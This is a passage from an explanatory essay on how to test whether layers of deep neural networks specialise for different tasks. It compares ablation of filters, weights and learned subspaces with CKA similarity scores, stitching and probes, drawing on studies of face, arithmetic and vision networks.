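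In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (2022), Dobs, Martinez and colleagues ablated filters in a network trained to recognize both faces and objects. They found it had developed separate systems for the two, although nothing in its design required this. The network also separated other visual categories to varying degrees.

That network has a single output layer covering 1,714 face identities and 423 object categories (Gupta and Dobs, 2025, *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*), and each task has its own images. Filters that matter only for faces may therefore be specialized for pictures of faces rather than for identifying people. A network that predicts age and smiling from the same photographs avoids this ambiguity.

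Ablation also has weaknesses. If two filters do the same job, removing either one may have no effect even though the task needs one of them. Setting a filter to zero can also give later layers activations they never normally receive, which is the same problem that undermines task loss matching. Replacing the filter's output with its average over many images disturbs later layers less.

### Silencing weights one at a time

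In their October 2026 study of networks trained on five calculations, Shi and colleagues silenced individual weights and measured how each calculation's output changed. For each calculation, they marked the quarter of each layer's weights that mattered most. The same weight could be marked for several calculations, or for all five.

In networks trained with a penalty on unneeded weights, the marked weights in early layers tended to serve several calculations, while those in deeper layers more often served one or a few. This pattern was consistent across separately trained networks. Without the penalty, however, the middle layer was the most specialized.

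They also kept only the weights marked for one calculation and turned off the rest. The reduced network still did well on that calculation but did worse on the others. Networks that did the arithmetic on pairs of handwritten digits gave a similar result, so the finding isn't limited to binary inputs.

Part of that selectivity comes from the test itself, because Shi and colleagues silenced output weights too. Each calculation has its own output units, so the weights leading to the other outputs have no effect on it and are among the first to be silenced. A stricter test would silence only hidden-layer weights. The finding about early and deep layers doesn't have this problem because it comes only from the hidden layers.

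A similarity score between tasks would not have shown the specialization, because all five calculations share the same hidden activations. CKA between the hidden layers also gave little sign of it, staying high as the penalty increased while specialization in the deepest layer rose sharply.

### Separate tasks in the same neurons

Tasks can also be separate when almost every neuron serves both of them. Suppose a layer has two units, and that $a$ is a signal for age and $s$ a signal for smiling:

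$$u_1 = a + s, \qquad u_2 = a - s.$$

Both units respond to both signals, so removing either unit damages both tasks. But half the sum of the units is the age signal $a$, and half their difference is the smile signal $s$. Setting the difference to zero while keeping the sum makes both units equal to $a$, which removes the smile signal and leaves age intact. The tasks occupy separate subspaces, or sets of directions in the layer's activity, even though neither has its own unit.

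CKA can't distinguish this layer from one with a dedicated unit for each signal. The two layers differ only by a rotation or reflection and a change of scale, so their score is exactly 1.

*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, also from October 2026, describes a way to find such subspaces in trained networks. The researchers transformed a layer's activations $h$ with a matrix $Q$ and divided the result into three parts:

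$$Qh = [\,z_A,\ z_B,\ z_{\text{rest}}\,].$$

They trained $Q$ so that $z_A$ was enough to perform task A and $z_B$ was enough to perform task B. Then they set $z_A$ or $z_B$ to zero, converted the activations back with $Q^{-1}$, and ran the rest of the network. They compared a $Q$ that could only assign whole units to tasks with one that could rotate the activations and one that could apply a more general linear transformation.

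The clearest result came from the tanh networks mentioned earlier, in which most units varied about as much during one task as during the other. One task was to respond in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and the other was to report which of two stimuli was stronger. The researchers scored the double dissociation with an index that counts selective damage and penalizes harm to the other task:

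| What the ablation removed | Tanh networks | Softplus networks |
|---|---|---|
| Units chosen by how their activity varied | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Subspaces found by rotation | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Subspaces found by a general linear transformation | 0.47 | 0.70 |

In the tanh networks, removing subspaces showed a clear separation between the tasks, but removing units showed none. A search for a better way to assign units to tasks raised the index only to 0.08.

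The researchers also looked for separate subspaces for content and style in vision models. They checked whether an image's nearest neighbors in each subspace shared its content or its style. In one vision transformer, a neighbor in the style subspace was 16 times as likely to share the image's style as a neighbor in the content subspace. When the method could only assign whole units to a subspace, the ratio was 1.1. The researchers didn't remove either subspace and measure the effect on a task, so the results show that content and style information can be separated, but not that later layers use them separately. Style was also hard to isolate in residual networks, the architecture behind much of the evidence on similarity between tasks.

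The two studies suggest that tasks in a layer that looks fully shared may rely on different weights, or on different directions in the activity of the same neurons. A researcher could test this at each depth of a joint age-and-smile network by searching for task-specific subspaces and removing them.

### Why similarity scores are still worth calculating

Similarity scores take much less computation than these tests. CKA requires running the photographs through each network once, and the stored activations can then be used to compare every pair of layers. An 18-layer residual network has roughly 4,000 filters, so removing them one at a time takes about 4,000 passes. Direct matching also takes fairly little computation, but the full evaluation in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* used more than 1.5 years of computing time on a single graphics processor.

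The scores also need no labels, and they can show which layers are worth testing more closely. If the similarity between age and smile networks falls sharply between layers 11 and 15, those are good layers to stitch and ablate first. *KLAS* (2026) uses similarity to help join networks for a better balance between accuracy and computation.

Researchers have also removed some layers because neighboring layers were highly similar. *Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026) partly supports this reasoning. It compared CKA between pairs of layers with a measure of how much one layer's computation depends on the other's, and found that more similar layers depended less on each other. But high similarity didn't guarantee that the layers did the same thing or that removing one was safe. A layer can depend only weakly on each of the others and still matter in combination with several of them.

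### What it takes to call a layer "generic" or "decision-making"

Calling a layer generic is a claim about which tasks could use it, so stitching is the most relevant test. To call the second layer generic for age and smiling, a researcher should show that direct matching works in both directions between age and smile networks, with accuracy falling by little more than it does between two age networks. An untrained second layer should do clearly worse, since otherwise the trained layer may work only because it passes the image along. The claim should also name the tasks, because a layer that works for age and smiling may not work for reading text.

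Whether tasks share a layer's features is a separate question. Only ablation inside the joint network can show which features each task relies on.

Calling a layer "decision-making" is a claim about what produces the network's answer. Low similarity between tasks isn't enough to support that claim, because two layers can differ simply by having discarded different information. A linear probe is a useful first test, and it should detect smiling much better from this layer than from the one before. But the network might not use the information the probe finds, so the researcher should also change the activations along the probe's direction, by an amount that occurs in real photographs, and check that the network's answer changes from "not smiling" to "smiling". The predicted age should stay the same, and equally large changes in random directions should have much less effect.

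A similar test can show whether two smile networks make the decision in the same way. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) made a small change to one language model's activations, carried it into another model through a linear map, and compared the effects on the two models' outputs. This test catches errors that similarity scores miss. Adding a random rotation to the map ruined its predictions of the second model's activations but left CKA unchanged, because CKA compares the two sets of activations without using the map. A rule that accepted a map if either CKA or the map's predictive score was above 0.5 passed 12 of 20 deliberately invalid cases.
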